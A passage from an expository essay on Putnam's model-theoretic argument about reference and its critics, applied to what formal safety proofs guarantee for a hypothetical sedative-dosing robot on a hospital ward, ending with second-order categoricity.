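3. By the completeness theorem T has a model, and by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems it has one with exactly as many objects as the world.
4. Match the objects of this model one-to-one with the things in the world, and let each predicate apply to the things whose partners it applied to. Under this reading T is true of the world.
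5. The reading meets all theoretical and operational constraints, and nothing else could disqualify it as unintended.
6. So T is true on an intended reading, and therefore true.
7. Metaphysical realists hold that T might nevertheless be false, and we can no longer make sense of that claim.

The matching has to agree with what people observe. Putnam assumes a stock of observation words, such as "red" and "touches", and a large set of things and events that people can perceive. The matching pairs each of these with its own counterpart, so that "touches" holds of two cups exactly when they touch. Molecules can also touch, but nobody perceives it, so observation doesn't settle which molecules "touches" applies to. The argument also assumes that the world is infinite. Putnam says that if it is finite, T should be compatible with the actual number of things in it, which Bianchi regards as cheating.

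The fourth step is older than Putnam. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can learn from physics only the structure of the world behind our perceptions, meaning that the unperceived things stand in relations with a certain pattern. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this is almost no information. Any set of pairs counts as a relation, so if there are enough things, then for any pattern we choose, some relation among them has it. On Russell's view, we would then learn very little from physics beyond how many unperceived things there are.

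If action 2 does harm patient b, through slow damage that no nurse has noticed, then S is false under its intended interpretation, because the ward still permits action 2. But S is true on a reading that keeps all the names and the extension of "Permitted" the same and takes "Harms" to hold only of the pair (1, a). The table compares this reading with the one that swaps the two actions.

| Facts on the ward | Reading | "1" names | "2" names | Permitted | Harms | S |
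|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 harms nobody | intended | 1 | 2 | {2} | {(1, a)} | true |
| Action 2 harms nobody | actions swapped | 2 | 1 | {1} | {(2, a)} | true |
| Action 2 harms b | intended | 1 | 2 | {2} | {(1, a), (2, b)} | false |
| Action 2 harms b | actions swapped | 2 | 1 | {1} | {(2, a), (1, b)} | false |
| Action 2 harms b | "Harms" read as (1, a) alone | 1 | 2 | {2} | {(1, a)} | true |

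Only the reading in the last row makes a false safety claim true. It is not a permutation of the intended reading, because it reduces the extension of Harms from two pairs to one, and rearranging the four objects cannot change the number of pairs. The swap gives "Harms" an odd reference but leaves S false as long as action 2 harms b.

Putnam's conclusion would not cover every case of this kind. If a blood test next month would reveal the damage to b, a theory that denies the damage makes a false prediction. That theory is not ideal, so the argument gives no reason to call it true. Putnam would deny that S might be false only if no possible observation could count against it. Harm that people have merely overlooked so far is therefore as possible on his view as on a realist's.

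van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, offers a counterexample to the ideal-theory argument that works in the same way as the last row. Imagine a language whose only non-logical word is "water", and a theory whose axioms state, for each number N, that at least N things are water and at least N things are not. The theory is consistent and settles every question that the language can express. But suppose every sample of water is a finite collection of molecules, and there are only finitely many water molecules in all. Then only finitely many things are water, and the theory is false on any reading where "water" denotes water.

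Putnam can answer that the constraints do not fix what "water" denotes. People will only classify finitely many things as water or not water, and a reading can classify the infinitely many others in whatever way makes the theory true. This reply saves the argument, but the conclusion now depends on the premise that "water" has no fixed extension beyond those verdicts. That premise is not a theorem of logic, and most people would reject it. Similarly, if "Harms" already means harm, the existence of the pair (1, a) does not make S true.

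Van Fraassen thinks the argument is sound for a language we do not understand, but not for our own. Anthropologists who had only recordings of an unknown language could not work out a unique translation, which is unsurprising. For our own language, Putnam tells his readers to pick a model and map it onto the world, but the theorems prove only that suitable mappings exist, not that we can specify one. Similarly, there are countless ways to put coordinates on a perfect geometrical sphere, but nobody can specify one, because no point is distinguished as the North Pole. We can do it on the Earth because we have independent ways to identify a place. So either we cannot describe the things in the world, in which case we cannot specify any interpretation at all, or we can describe them, in which case we can say that an interpretation is wrong if it assigns anything but cats to "cat". It therefore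 does not follow that a theory in our own language is true just because it is true on some interpretation.

### Is the world just a set?

Bianchi objects that the fourth step treats the world as a bare set of individuals, onto which a theory could be projected in endlessly many ways. Individuals also have properties and stand in relations, and the extensions of predicates are meant to represent these. A permuted interpretation often assigns a predicate something like the class of all male dogs and female cats. Set theory permits such a class, but Bianchi sees no reason to believe that a property corresponds to it. If interpretations must map predicates, as far as possible, to natural properties and relations, there may be only one that fits. David Lewis makes a related proposal, that the world itself makes natural candidates more eligible for reference.

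However, Bianchi concedes in a footnote that one cannot use this objection against Putnam, because it presupposes a solution to the problem. Putnam would ask what makes the word "natural" pick out the natural properties. The objection does show that the permutation argument relies on the assumption that any class could be the meaning of a predicate. Newman's objection to Russell relies on the same assumption about relations.

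Sher objects mainly to Putnam's using model theory at all. Tarski devised its models to identify logical consequence, which requires keeping the meanings of the logical words fixed and varying all the others. Some models therefore give "Harms" unintended extensions by design, and it is unsurprising that model theory fails to determine what the word refers to. This diagnosis is fair, and it explains why adding axioms does not determine reference. But Putnam could accept it and still ask the realist what does. An obvious candidate is a causal connection between words and things, which Putnam dismisses as "just adding more theory".

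### What Putnam concluded

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam blames this difficulty on a picture in which people first master the use of a language and then have to find an interpretation for it among models that exist "out there", independently of any description. He does not conclude that nobody knows what they are talking about. He calls it nonsense to say that someone knows how to use their language but wonders how to single out its interpretation: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

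Putnam's alternative explains understanding in terms of verification. To understand a sentence is to have mastered ways of telling whether it is correct, and these ways may develop over time. Someone who understands English in this sense can say that "cat" refers to cats, and that a model which exchanges cats and dogs is unintended because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. Putnam regards both remarks as trivially true. Van Fraassen gives a very similar answer, but Putnam holds that the metaphysical realist cannot give it without first explaining how the words in "'cat' refers to cats" came to refer to things in the world. On Putnam's account, then, the ward's engineers can say without any mystery that "Harms" means harm and that the reading (1, a) is wrong.

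The account has a drawback for mathematics. Putnam suggests that some facts are "soft", meaning they depend partly on our interests and decisions, and "V = L" may be one of them. He thinks it would be wrong to regard an intelligent species as simply mistaken if its mathematics rejected the axiom of choice.

Putnam called the resulting position internal realism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* reports that he never meant it as a form of scepticism. He thought the sceptic and the metaphysical realist both wrongly assume a vantage point outside every language. Within a decade he had begun to doubt his appeal to verification, and he eventually gave up internal realism.

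## What a proof about harm guarantees when its axioms have many models

A proof about harm can still be useful even though the symbol "Harms" has unintended readings on a ward with only four objects. If the axioms are true under the intended reading, anything proved from them is also true under that reading, whatever other readings also make the axioms true.

### The soundness argument

So far S, the sentence that no permitted action harms a patient, has been a requirement that the ward happens to meet. To prove it, the engineers need axioms. Suppose action 1 gives a patient 10 mg of a sedative and action 2 gives 2 mg. Patient a tolerates up to 5 mg and patient b up to 20 mg. Low(x) means that action x gives 5 mg or less, and Exceeds(x, y) means that x gives more than patient y tolerates. The theory T has four axioms:

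- A1: ∀x (Permitted(x) → Low(x)). The ward's rules permit only doses of 5 mg or less.
- A2: ∀x ∀y (Low(x) → ¬Exceeds(x, y)). A dose of 5 mg or less is within every patient's limit.
- A3: ∀x ∀y (Harms(x, y) → Exceeds(x, y)). An action harms a patient only if it exceeds that patient's limit.
- A4: Permitted(2). The rules permit action 2.

The proof of S is short. Take any permitted action x and any patient y. By A1, x is a low dose, so by A2 it does not exceed y's limit. By A3 it would exceed the limit if it harmed y, so it does not harm y. (A4 plays no part in this proof.) The soundness argument then runs as follows:

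1. S is provable from T.
2. Therefore every structure that makes T true makes S true.
3. The intended interpretation makes T true.
4. Therefore S is true under the intended interpretation, which means that no permitted action harms a patient.

The second step is the soundness theorem, which the University of Birmingham's *The Soundness Theorem for first-order logic* states in almost the same words. With the domain and the names fixed, there are 4,096 ways to choose extensions for the four relation symbols, and 11 of them make T true. One is the intended reading. In another, action 1 exceeds both patients' limits but harms only b. S is true in all 11. T also has infinite models, because nothing in it limits the number of objects. The argument would be just as good if T had only one model.

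### Knowing that the axioms are true

Logic cannot supply the third step, and different axioms need different evidence. One checks A1 and A4 against the ward's rules and A2 against the patients' charts. A3 is the hardest to check, because one has to know what the sedative does to people and which of its effects count as harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof about an AI system depends on assumptions that may be wrong, but reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to adjust a guarantee for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe relative to it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes 600 decisions, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 55% if ε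 is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. This adjustment covers errors about what will happen, such as a wrong dose limit, but not a specification that uses "Harms" for the wrong thing from the start, since that error has no separate chance of occurring at each step.

### Where extra models do matter

If S is false in any model of T, even an unintended one, nobody can prove S from T. The model in which the pump shuts off at a nonstandard step blocks a proof in this way.

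Murali, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs*, give an example about lists of numbers, which we can read as schedules of doses in milligrams. A check accepts a one-dose schedule if the dose is 1 mg. It accepts a longer schedule if the first two doses are equal and the check accepts the schedule that remains after removing the first dose. Every accepted finite schedule therefore begins with 1 mg. But the axioms also have a model with an endless schedule of 2 mg doses. The check can accept this schedule and every remainder of it without violating the definition, because there is no last dose that would have to be 1 mg.

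The program verifiers that Murali and colleagues study, Liquid Haskell and Leon, work mainly by replacing functions with their definitions. For a broad class of claims, Murali and colleagues prove a result much like the one Elad and colleagues proved for separation logic, that any valid claim the method fails to prove is false in some rogue model. The method can never prove that an accepted schedule begins with 1 mg, because the axioms also allow an endless schedule. The user has to add the claim as a lemma and prove it by induction on the length of the schedule, which excludes the endless one. An axiom that every list has a finite length would not help, since a nonstandard number could serve as the length. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* describes a search for finite countermodels of increasing size to help diagnose such failures. These countermodels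 may indicate an infinite one and hint at the source of the error.

These errors are on the safe side. A harmless robot may be kept off the ward for lack of a proof, but an extra model cannot make a false S provable from true axioms.

The other, more serious problem concerns the evidence for T. Suppose staff kept records for a year and never saw an action within the limits do any harm. This supports A3, but it supports A3 equally well if "Harms" means "causes harm that staff notice before the patient goes home". If action 2 does b the slow, unnoticed damage imagined earlier, A3 and S are true on this second reading and false on the intended one, so the engineers have good evidence for a claim other than the one they intended.

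Putnam (1977) gives the extreme case in *Realism and Reason*, where he constructs a reading of an ideal theory that fits every observation as well as the intended reading does. The ward's problem is milder because a blood test could still distinguish the two readings of "Harms". No test can distinguish the intended reading from one that merely permutes the objects, but A3 has the same truth value on both, so any evidence that supports it on one also supports it on the other.

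### Four ways for the guarantee to fail

Suppose the engineers have a valid proof of S, but the robot harms a patient anyway, or the staff cannot agree whether it did. Any of four things may have gone wrong.

A symbol is indeterminate when nothing in people's use of the word settles which of several relations it stands for. Suppose action 2 leaves patient b drowsy for an hour, and half the staff would call this harm. If it is harm, A3 and S are false, and if it isn't, both are true. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate for this reason. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis calls such cases moderate indeterminacy. He takes an example from Hartry Field, the word "mass" in Newton's physics, which may refer equally to two candidates. The rival readings have much in common, unlike cats and cherries. The engineers can choose one of them, or prove S for the reading that counts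 the most cases as harm. That proof also covers the narrower readings, because removing pairs from the extension of Harms cannot make S false.

An axiom can also be misformalized, which means that even when every symbol is interpreted as intended, the axiom differs in meaning from the informal claim it was written to express. Suppose a pharmacist tells the engineers that 5 mg is within the limit of every patient whose kidneys work, and they leave out the condition about kidneys when they write A2. When b's kidneys fail, b's limit falls to 1 mg and action 2 harms b. A2 is then false, although the pharmacist's claim is still true.

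A slip of this kind is harder to catch in the specification, because all the axioms may be true. The engineers might write ∀x (Permitted(x) → ∃y ¬Harms(x, y)) when they mean that a permitted action harms nobody. The formula requires only that each permitted action leave something unharmed. The rules could permit action 1 and still meet this requirement, since action 1 does not harm b.

Alternatively, A3 could mean exactly what its writers intended but express a false medical belief. For example, patient b could be allergic to the sedative and react to 2 mg, even though that dose is well within b's limit.

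Finally, the binding may misclassify cases. A binding is whatever decides in practice when a predicate applies, such as a sensor, code or a trained classifier. The robot's scale is meant to identify low doses, but it is worn and reads 10 mg as 1 mg. The robot therefore mistakes action 1 for a permitted action, performs it, and harms patient a. The ward's rules never permitted action 1, so all four axioms and S are still true. In an AI system, a neural network may do the scale's job. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications written in logic at the top level that use neural components as "learned bindings" of human concepts to physical states.

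Only the indeterminate symbol is a problem about reference, because it leaves the third step of the soundness argument without a single interpretation to be about. A false axiom makes that step false, and so does the missing condition about kidneys. When the mistake is in the specification, the argument is sound but proves the wrong sentence. With the worn scale, the argument is also sound, but the robot doesn't do what S is about. If engineers added an axiom that the scale is accurate, this last fault would become a false axiom, so the boundary between the two kinds of fault depends on how much of the robot the theory describes.

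### Vacuous satisfaction

A specification is vacuously satisfied if it is true only because the condition it restricts never occurs. If the ward permits no action, S is true, and so is "every permitted action harms every patient". This is a special case of misformalization. The engineers wanted a robot that treats patients without harming them, but S does not require it to treat anyone. A4 is in the theory to exclude this case. Without A4, 121 choices of extensions make the other axioms true, and in 100 of them nothing is permitted.

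*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is vacuously true of any system that never receives a request. It also describes a common test for vacuity, which is to replace part of the specification with something else and check whether the result is still true. For the ward, we can replace ¬Harms(x, y) in S with a statement that is always false. The result is true if nothing is permitted and false if A4 holds.

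This happens often in practice. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The IBM researchers added that such passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Vacuity in practice*, however, notes later studies in which the engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

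A proof also guarantees nothing when the axioms have no model. If somebody adds ¬Low(2) to T by mistake, A1 and A4 still yield Low(2), so the theory is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including S. Any model of T, even an unintended one whose objects are numbers, shows that T is consistent.

### Whether the argument assumes what Putnam denies

Putnam would question the third step. If no fact determines which interpretation is intended, it is unclear what it means to say that the intended interpretation makes T true.

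The engineers don't need to answer Putnam about permuted readings, since T and S have the same truth values on all of them. They do need an answer for readings that differ over A3, such as the one on which "Harms" covers only noticed harm.

Someone who accepts ordinary talk of truth can state the argument without the word "interpretation". The engineers say in English that permitted doses are at most 5 mg, that such doses are within every patient's limit, and that a dose harms a patient only if it exceeds the limit. They conclude that no permitted dose harms a patient. Neither the premises nor the conclusion mentions a structure. If someone asks whether "harms" applies to cases of harm, the engineers can answer as van Fraassen does about "cat". He calls "'cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It might have been false, since English could have developed so that "cat" denoted rats, but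 nobody who uses the word can coherently deny it. In his view, it makes no sense to worry that some green things might lie outside the extension of "green".

Frisch (1999), in *Van Fraassen's Dissolution of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument*, objects that van Fraassen's reply does not answer Putnam's question of what makes "cat" refer to cats. Frisch thinks the reply works only when combined with Putnam's own view that use fixes meaning. On that view, sentences such as "'cat' refers to cats" simply define "refers".

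Frisch seems right that van Fraassen leaves this question unanswered, but the soundness argument does not depend on the answer. It requires that "harms" apply to cases of harm, and all three philosophers accept this kind of claim about our own words, though they disagree about how to explain it. If the lack of an explanation undermined the proof about the robot, it would equally undermine a nurse's report that patient a slept well.

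This reply covers only words the speaker already uses. Van Fraassen imagines a Dutch speaker, Piet, who is learning English and asks, in Dutch, whether "cat" is a word for cats. This is an empirical question, so Piet has to investigate how English speakers use the word. The symbol "Harms" belongs to the engineers' own language as long as they use it as an abbreviation for the English word. If a trained classifier decides when the symbol applies, the engineers are in Piet's position. They have to find out whether the cases it labels as harm are cases of harm, and the proof of S doesn't help them do that.

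## Causal constraints on reference and the just-more-theory reply

Most people would say that "cat" refers to cats rather than cherries because cats, unlike cherries, had something to do with how English speakers came to use the word. Causal theories of reference develop this answer. Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, describes the best-known version, by the philosopher Saul Kripke. A word acquires its referent in something like a naming ceremony, and later speakers refer to the same thing because a chain of causes links their use of the word to that ceremony. For example, parents name a baby, friends pick up the name from the parents, and years later a stranger who has only read the name in a newspaper can use it to refer to that person.

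If this is right, an interpretation must do more than make the accepted sentences true. *The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) formulates the extra requirement as a Causal Constraint: an intended interpretation must respect all appropriate causal connections between words and objects. A permuted reading may assign to "cat" a jumble of molecules scattered across space and time. The constraint excludes this reading because nobody's use of "cat" is causally connected to that jumble in the appropriate way.

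Putnam knew the causal answer well. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causality had seemed to connect language to reality until his argument made it just one more relation among many.

### Putnam's reply

Putnam's reply to the causal theorist has these steps:

1. Suppose causal connections fix what words refer to. This is an empirical claim about the world, so it belongs in the ideal theory along with physics and biology.
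2. Add the claim to the ideal theory T to get a larger theory, T⁺.
3. T⁺ is consistent, so the constructions that gave T unintended readings also give T⁺ unintended readings.
4. On these readings "causes" and "refers" may change their meanings along with "cat", and the added claim is still true.
5. Unintended readings therefore remain, however much causal theory we add.

Lampronti adapts a parable that Putnam used to illustrate the just-more-theory reply. Suppose all men speak English under one interpretation and all women under another. The two interpretations make exactly the same sentences true but assign different meanings to "causes", "fixes" and "refers". A male and a female philosopher both say that causation fixes reference. Both are right, but they mean different things, and they could never discover this by talking to each other. Putnam concludes that saying "causation fixes reference"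 cannot fix anything unless its words already refer determinately.

### Conforming to a constraint

Michael Devitt objected to this reply in 1983 and restates the objection in *On Determining Reference* (Devitt 1997), using his cat Nana as an example. The sentence "Nana is a cat" stays true if "Nana" refers to the neighbour's dog and "cat" refers to dogs. Devitt argues that the causal relation between the word "Nana" and the cat excludes this reading, and that no sentence about causation is needed to exclude it. If Putnam then asks what makes "causes" refer to causation, Devitt's answer is again a causal relation, however many times the question is repeated. Putnam had accurately described this position as the claim that reference is fixed "by causation itself", but he rejected it as question-begging. Devitt makes the same complaint about Putnam.

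Lewis generalizes the objection to any constraint C. C-theory is the set of sentences that describe C. An interpretation satisfies C-theory if it makes those sentences true, and it conforms to C if its assignments meet the constraint. The reading with Fido can satisfy the causal theory if "causes" is given a suitable new meaning, but it doesn't conform to the causal constraint, because the wrong animal is at the end of the chain. Putnam's step 5 is about satisfying C-theory, whereas the causal theorist claimed only that intended interpretations conform to C.

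This distinction looks too simple for Putnam to have missed, so Lewis tries to explain why the reply is tempting. He begins with a method that clearly works for introducing new words. A detective describes what an unknown culprit did and names the culprit "Jack the Ripper". If exactly one person fits the description, the name refers to that person. The method can also introduce several names at once, such as names for two accomplices, but the description must use older words that already refer.

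Global descriptivism applies the same method to the whole vocabulary, so the intended interpretation is whichever one makes our total theory true, or as nearly true as possible. No older vocabulary remains to restrict the candidates, and almost any world contains enough things to make almost any consistent theory true. Lewis compares this to a joke about a theorist who dismisses a counterexample as a misunderstanding because he intended his words to have no counterexamples. Putnam concludes that an ideal theory cannot be false. Lewis points out that the theory need not even be ideal, and he takes the result to refute global descriptivism, at least as the whole truth about reference.

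Lewis also thinks the rules of debate favour Putnam. A challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent describes some constraint. The challenger then asks what gives the words of that description their reference. The respondent begs the question if he repeats his answer, and if he gives a different one, the challenger asks the same about its words. The respondent can never win, but his first answer may still have been correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint they describe. Lewis credits Devitt with this diagnosis and compares the challenger to a sceptic about empirical knowledge.

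Lewis's other, deeper explanation concerns what would make a causal theory of reference true. One answer is that we make it true, since language depends on human conventions and we have adopted one on which reference works causally. Putnam seems to accept this answer when he writes that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". But if a stipulation establishes the constraint, that stipulation is something we say or think, so it is part of our total theory and can be reinterpreted with the rest. Lewis grants that the just-more-theory reply would then succeed. He concludes that this purely voluntarist view of reference must be wrong, and that what people say and think does not settle what they refer to, or even how that gets settled.

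Putnam exempts philosophers who believe that the mind grasps its objects by some supernatural faculty. Lewis finds this puzzling. He doesn't see how intuiting Nana with a sixth sense could connect a word to her any better than holding her does, and the word "intuits" is as open to reinterpretation as "causes". He suggests that Putnam may exempt them because they deny that reference depends on stipulation. In that case, a causal theorist can claim the same exemption.

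Lewis prefers causal descriptivism to a causal theory of reference. He puts causal descriptions into the theory, so that "beech tree" refers to whatever is the source, in a certain way, of one's uses of "beech tree". He admits that this is just more theory, and he looks for the missing constraint in the naturalness of the referents. He advises causal theorists, "don't trade in your genuine causal theory for causal descriptivism".

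### Reference and reference*

Devitt no longer thinks his 1983 reply was complete. Causation is everywhere, so uses of "cat" also stand in some causal relation to dogs. We can call that relation causation* and say that "cat" refers* to dogs because of it. The causal theory distinguishes reference from reference*, but doesn't explain why the difference matters. Answering that reference is simply the relation we call "reference" would be naive. It would be like saying that fatherhood is the relation Bill Clinton bears to Chelsea Clinton and not the one he bears to Newt Gingrich, which teaches us nothing about fatherhood. An informative answer would include what fatherhood explains, such as certain similarities between a father and his child.

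He answers that reference explains what people do. Suppose a woman sees Nana, thinks "I love that cat", and strokes her. The fact that the thought is about cats helps to explain both why she strokes Nana and how seeing Nana produced the thought. The fact that "cat" refers* to dogs explains neither.

One of Putnam's two further objections relies on the reinterpretation in which "a cat is on a mat" is about cherries on trees but keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Putnam infers that the sentence describes the same event under both interpretations, so nothing can be causally connected to what it describes under one but not the other. Devitt finds this hard to accept, but replies that even if Putnam were right, his point would be about events. The causal theory requires a difference between cats and cherries, which plainly have different effects.

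Putnam also objects that nature does not single out "the cause" of an event from its background conditions. A match lights because somebody struck it and because there was oxygen in the room, and which of these we call the cause depends on our interests. Devitt accepts that people select the cause, but assumes that something in nature distinguishes the relation between "cat" and cats from the relation between "cat" and dogs. He admits that he has nothing interesting to say about causation to support this assumption. He adds that if it is false, psychology, economics and history lose their causal explanations too.

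### What can be said for Putnam

It is fair to complain that a realist who appeals to "causation itself" assumes that this phrase picks out one relation, when whether any phrase does so is in dispute. But Putnam set out to show that metaphysical realism is incoherent. For that he needs premises that a realist accepts, and she does not accept that a constraint works only by making sentences true. The just-more-theory reply therefore shows only that she cannot prove to a sceptic that her words refer determinately, not that they don't. Putnam may not have been trying to refute the realist from premises she accepts. Hodesdon, in *The metaphysics of the model-theoretic arguments*, reads him as trying to undercut the debate, because the realist's defence cannot count against the opposite view.

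Later defenders have focused instead on the empirical status of the causal theory. Igor Douven emphasizes that a theory of reference must be as empirical as any other science, which Lampronti calls the minimum requirement for a plausible one. Button combines this idea with the realist's own claim that even an ideal theory might be radically false. The resulting argument is roughly that the causal theory is empirical, so it is part of the ideal theory and might be false along with the rest. The realist must then take seriously the possibility that nothing connects her words to the world. But if nothing did, her words could not express that worry. She could avoid this problem by exempting the causal theory from doubt, but then it would no longer be empirical, and Putnam would call it magic.

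This argument is better than the original reply because it does not depend on confusing C with C-theory. But it requires that everything in an ideal theory might be false at once. Someone who thinks that our best theory could be wrong about electrons or the distant past, but not about whether "cat" has anything to do with cats, can ignore the argument. That more modest realism is enough for the engineers on the ward.

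Bob Hale and Crispin Wright, whom Button cites, have ruled out some of the alternatives to a causal constraint. They pointed out in 1997 that permuted readings remain possible even if second-order variables must range over all collections of objects in the domain. Like Putnam, they also suggest permuting the objects of each possible situation separately, which preserves every sentence's truth value in that situation. Vann McGee objects that a name like "Ajax" should denote the same object in every situation where that object exists, which separate permutations generally violate.

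Shamik Dasgupta (2018) argues that Putnam's worry survives even if we grant Lewis's distinction between natural and gerrymandered properties. Suppose some people sort things by properties that look gerrymandered to us, and have their own words for the special status of these properties and for the value of theorizing in terms of them. If each side can praise its own classification by its own standard, it is unclear what makes ours objectively better. The same question arises for causation and causation*. Devitt can answer that reference explains why the woman stroked Nana, but an opponent can answer that reference* explains* it. The exchange then begins to look like the deadlock that Lewis described, and rules that let a side win automatically tell us little about cats.

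### A definition and a cable

On the ward, the difference between theory and constraint is the difference between writing an axiom and plugging in a cable. Suppose the engineers worry that "Harms" has unintended readings, and add a definition:

D: ∀x ∀y (Harms(x, y) ↔ Exceeds(x, y))

Let D be the definition that an action harms a patient exactly when its dose exceeds what the patient tolerates. With two actions and two patients, Harms and Exceeds each have 16 possible extensions, which makes 256 combinations. D excludes the 240 in which the two extensions differ. But Harms can still have any of its 16 extensions, because Exceeds can always have the same one. If Exceeds were defined in terms of a third symbol, the same problem would arise for that symbol.

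If the staff already understand "exceeds", D does give "Harms" a meaning, as the detective's description does for "Jack the Ripper". Most useful definitions work like this. The definition of harm by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, with its utilities and causal equations, is theory in the same sense. It describes causes, but nothing in the formula connects its variables to a patient.

Suppose each patient wears a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to estimate blood oxygen. The robot's program records Harms(x, y) if patient y's reading drops below 90% within an hour of action x. Cables connect the clips on a and b to the inputs labelled "a" and "b", and the commands "1" and "2" open valves that release 10 mg and 2 mg of the sedative. This setup is a binding, and it works whether or not anyone describes it. If the engineers delete every axiom about oximeters, a low reading still makes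 the robot record harm. Unplugging a patient's clip changes none of the axioms, but the robot no longer responds to that patient.

The table shows which unintended interpretations remain given only the definition, and which remain if an interpretation must also fit the wiring.

| Reading | Allowed by D | Allowed by the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Actions 1 and 2 swapped throughout | yes | no: command "1" releases 10 mg |
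| Patients replaced with numbers | yes | no: numbers wear no clips |
| "Harms" covers only (1, a), although action 2 also lowers b's oxygen below 90% | yes | no: b's clip registers the drop |
| "Harms" covers only (1, a), although action 2 does b slow damage that leaves the oxygen normal | yes | yes |
| "Harms" means "lowers the oximeter reading below 90%" | yes | yes |

The wiring excludes the strange readings from Putnam's theorems. Some would remain if the theory also mentioned things without causes or effects. Button notes that if mathematical objects have no causal role, they can still be permuted among themselves. This does no harm on the ward, because if we exchange the numbers 5 and 7 and adjust "less than" and every measurement to match, each patient still has the same dose and the same tolerance.

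### Which cause is the meaning

The last two rows of the table are harder to exclude. When action 1 harms patient a, the sedative slows a's breathing, the oxygen in the blood falls, the finger absorbs light differently, the current in the clip changes, and a number in the robot's memory drops. Each of these events helps cause the record Harms(1, a). A theory on which a symbol refers to what causes its use therefore needs a rule for which of these causes the symbol refers to. Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the intended cause is usually distant and there are always nearer ones.

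A causal theory that cannot distinguish the intended cause from the others also leaves no room for error. Cold fingers, for example, can produce a low reading. We would call that a false alarm, but if "Harms" refers to whatever triggers the record, then it refers to harm or cold fingers, and the alarm was correct. Jerry Fodor, who defended a causal theory of mental content, called this the disjunction problem.

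Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Cold fingers set off the alarm only because low oxygen does, but low oxygen would still set it off if warm clips stopped cold fingers from doing so. This handles the false alarm fairly well, but it seems to give the wrong answer about distance. Low oxygen sets off the alarm only by way of the light, and the light would set it off even if blood did not change colour as it lost oxygen. By the same test, the symbol should refer to a pattern of light.

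Devitt acknowledges a similar gap, which he calls the qua-problem. When somebody names a cat, the causal chain also leads back to a part of the cat, and the word "cat" has causal links to mammals as well as to cats. He doubts that causal history alone can determine which of these the name or word stands for. His appeal to explanation helps only a little with the robot. We can explain why it withheld a second dose by saying either that the first had harmed a or that a's oxygen reading had dropped. The second explanation is better because it also covers the false alarms.

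The engineers can still test the oximeter against their own word "harm". One useful test case is a patient on extra oxygen, whose reading can stay normal for some time while their breathing becomes dangerously slow.

Such tests matter more for a trained classifier, because its designers do not choose which link in the causal chain it responds to. Suppose they train it on records in which nurses marked the harmed patients. Harm caused many of the marks, but so did the visible symptoms and the fact that nurses noticed them. If these always occurred together in the records, a classifier that tracks any one of them fits the training data equally well. Telling whether it tracks harm or noticed harm would require records of harm that the nurses missed.

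## Second-order logic and categoricity

Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, point out that it is much harder to explain why "27" refers to 27, and not to some other object, than why "cat" refers to cats, because cats affect the people who talk about them and numbers do not. Using a stronger logic is another way to exclude unintended interpretations in mathematics. Some second-order theories of infinite domains are categorical, meaning that all their models are isomorphic. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, no first-order theory in a countable language is categorical if it has an infinite model.

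### Dedekind's theorem

Richard Dedekind published the central result in 1888. Second-order arithmetic, or PA², has three axioms about 0 and the successor operation, which leads from each number to the next:

- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- Induction: ∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))) → ∀y X(y)). If 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it.

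The variable X ranges over every collection of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it. Dedekind proved that any two models of these axioms, M and N, are isomorphic:

1. Consider the collections of pairs that contain the pair of the two zeros and that, whenever they contain (x, y), also contain the pair of their successors. Let F be the smallest such collection.
2. M's zero has exactly one partner in F. If it had a second one, we could delete that pair without violating the conditions in step 1, because zero is not a successor. F would then not be the smallest collection.
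3. If x has exactly one partner y, then the successor of x has exactly one partner, the successor of y. We could delete any other partner for the same reason, because only x has that successor.
4. By induction in M, every object in M has exactly one partner. The same argument in N shows that every object in N has exactly one partner.
5. F is therefore a one-to-one matching that preserves zero and successor.

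Once we know what zero and successor are, equations such as x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 determine addition and multiplication.

The fourth step applies M's induction axiom to the property "has exactly one partner in F", which depends on N. First-order induction covers only properties definable in M's own language, so a first-order version of the proof fails at this step.

The second-order axiom also excludes the interpretation in which the pump runs through every ordinary step and shuts off at a nonstandard one. Step 0 is ordinary, and so is the successor of any ordinary step, so by induction all steps are ordinary. The sentence ∃t ¬On(t) now means that the pump shuts off after finitely many steps, and the engineers don't have to choose a bound such as 600.

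### Zermelo's theorem

Ernst Zermelo proved a slightly weaker result for set theory in 1930, now called quasi-categoricity. Given two models of second-order ZFC (the ZF axioms with the axiom of choice), either they are isomorphic or one is isomorphic to an initial segment of the other. Sets come in stages, and the second-order axioms require each stage to contain every collection of sets from earlier stages. Two models that agree up to some stage therefore also agree at the next, and can differ only in how many stages they have.

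The agreement among Zermelo's models is enough to settle some famous questions in principle, including the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. The first-order ZFC axioms neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, but it concerns only sets from early stages, so it is either true in all of Zermelo's models or false in all of them. Georg Kreisel concluded in 1967 that it has a determinate truth value, although nobody knows which. By the same reasoning, Zermelo's models agree on whether the heads in Putnam's infinite series of coin tosses form a constructible set.

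### Full and Henkin semantics

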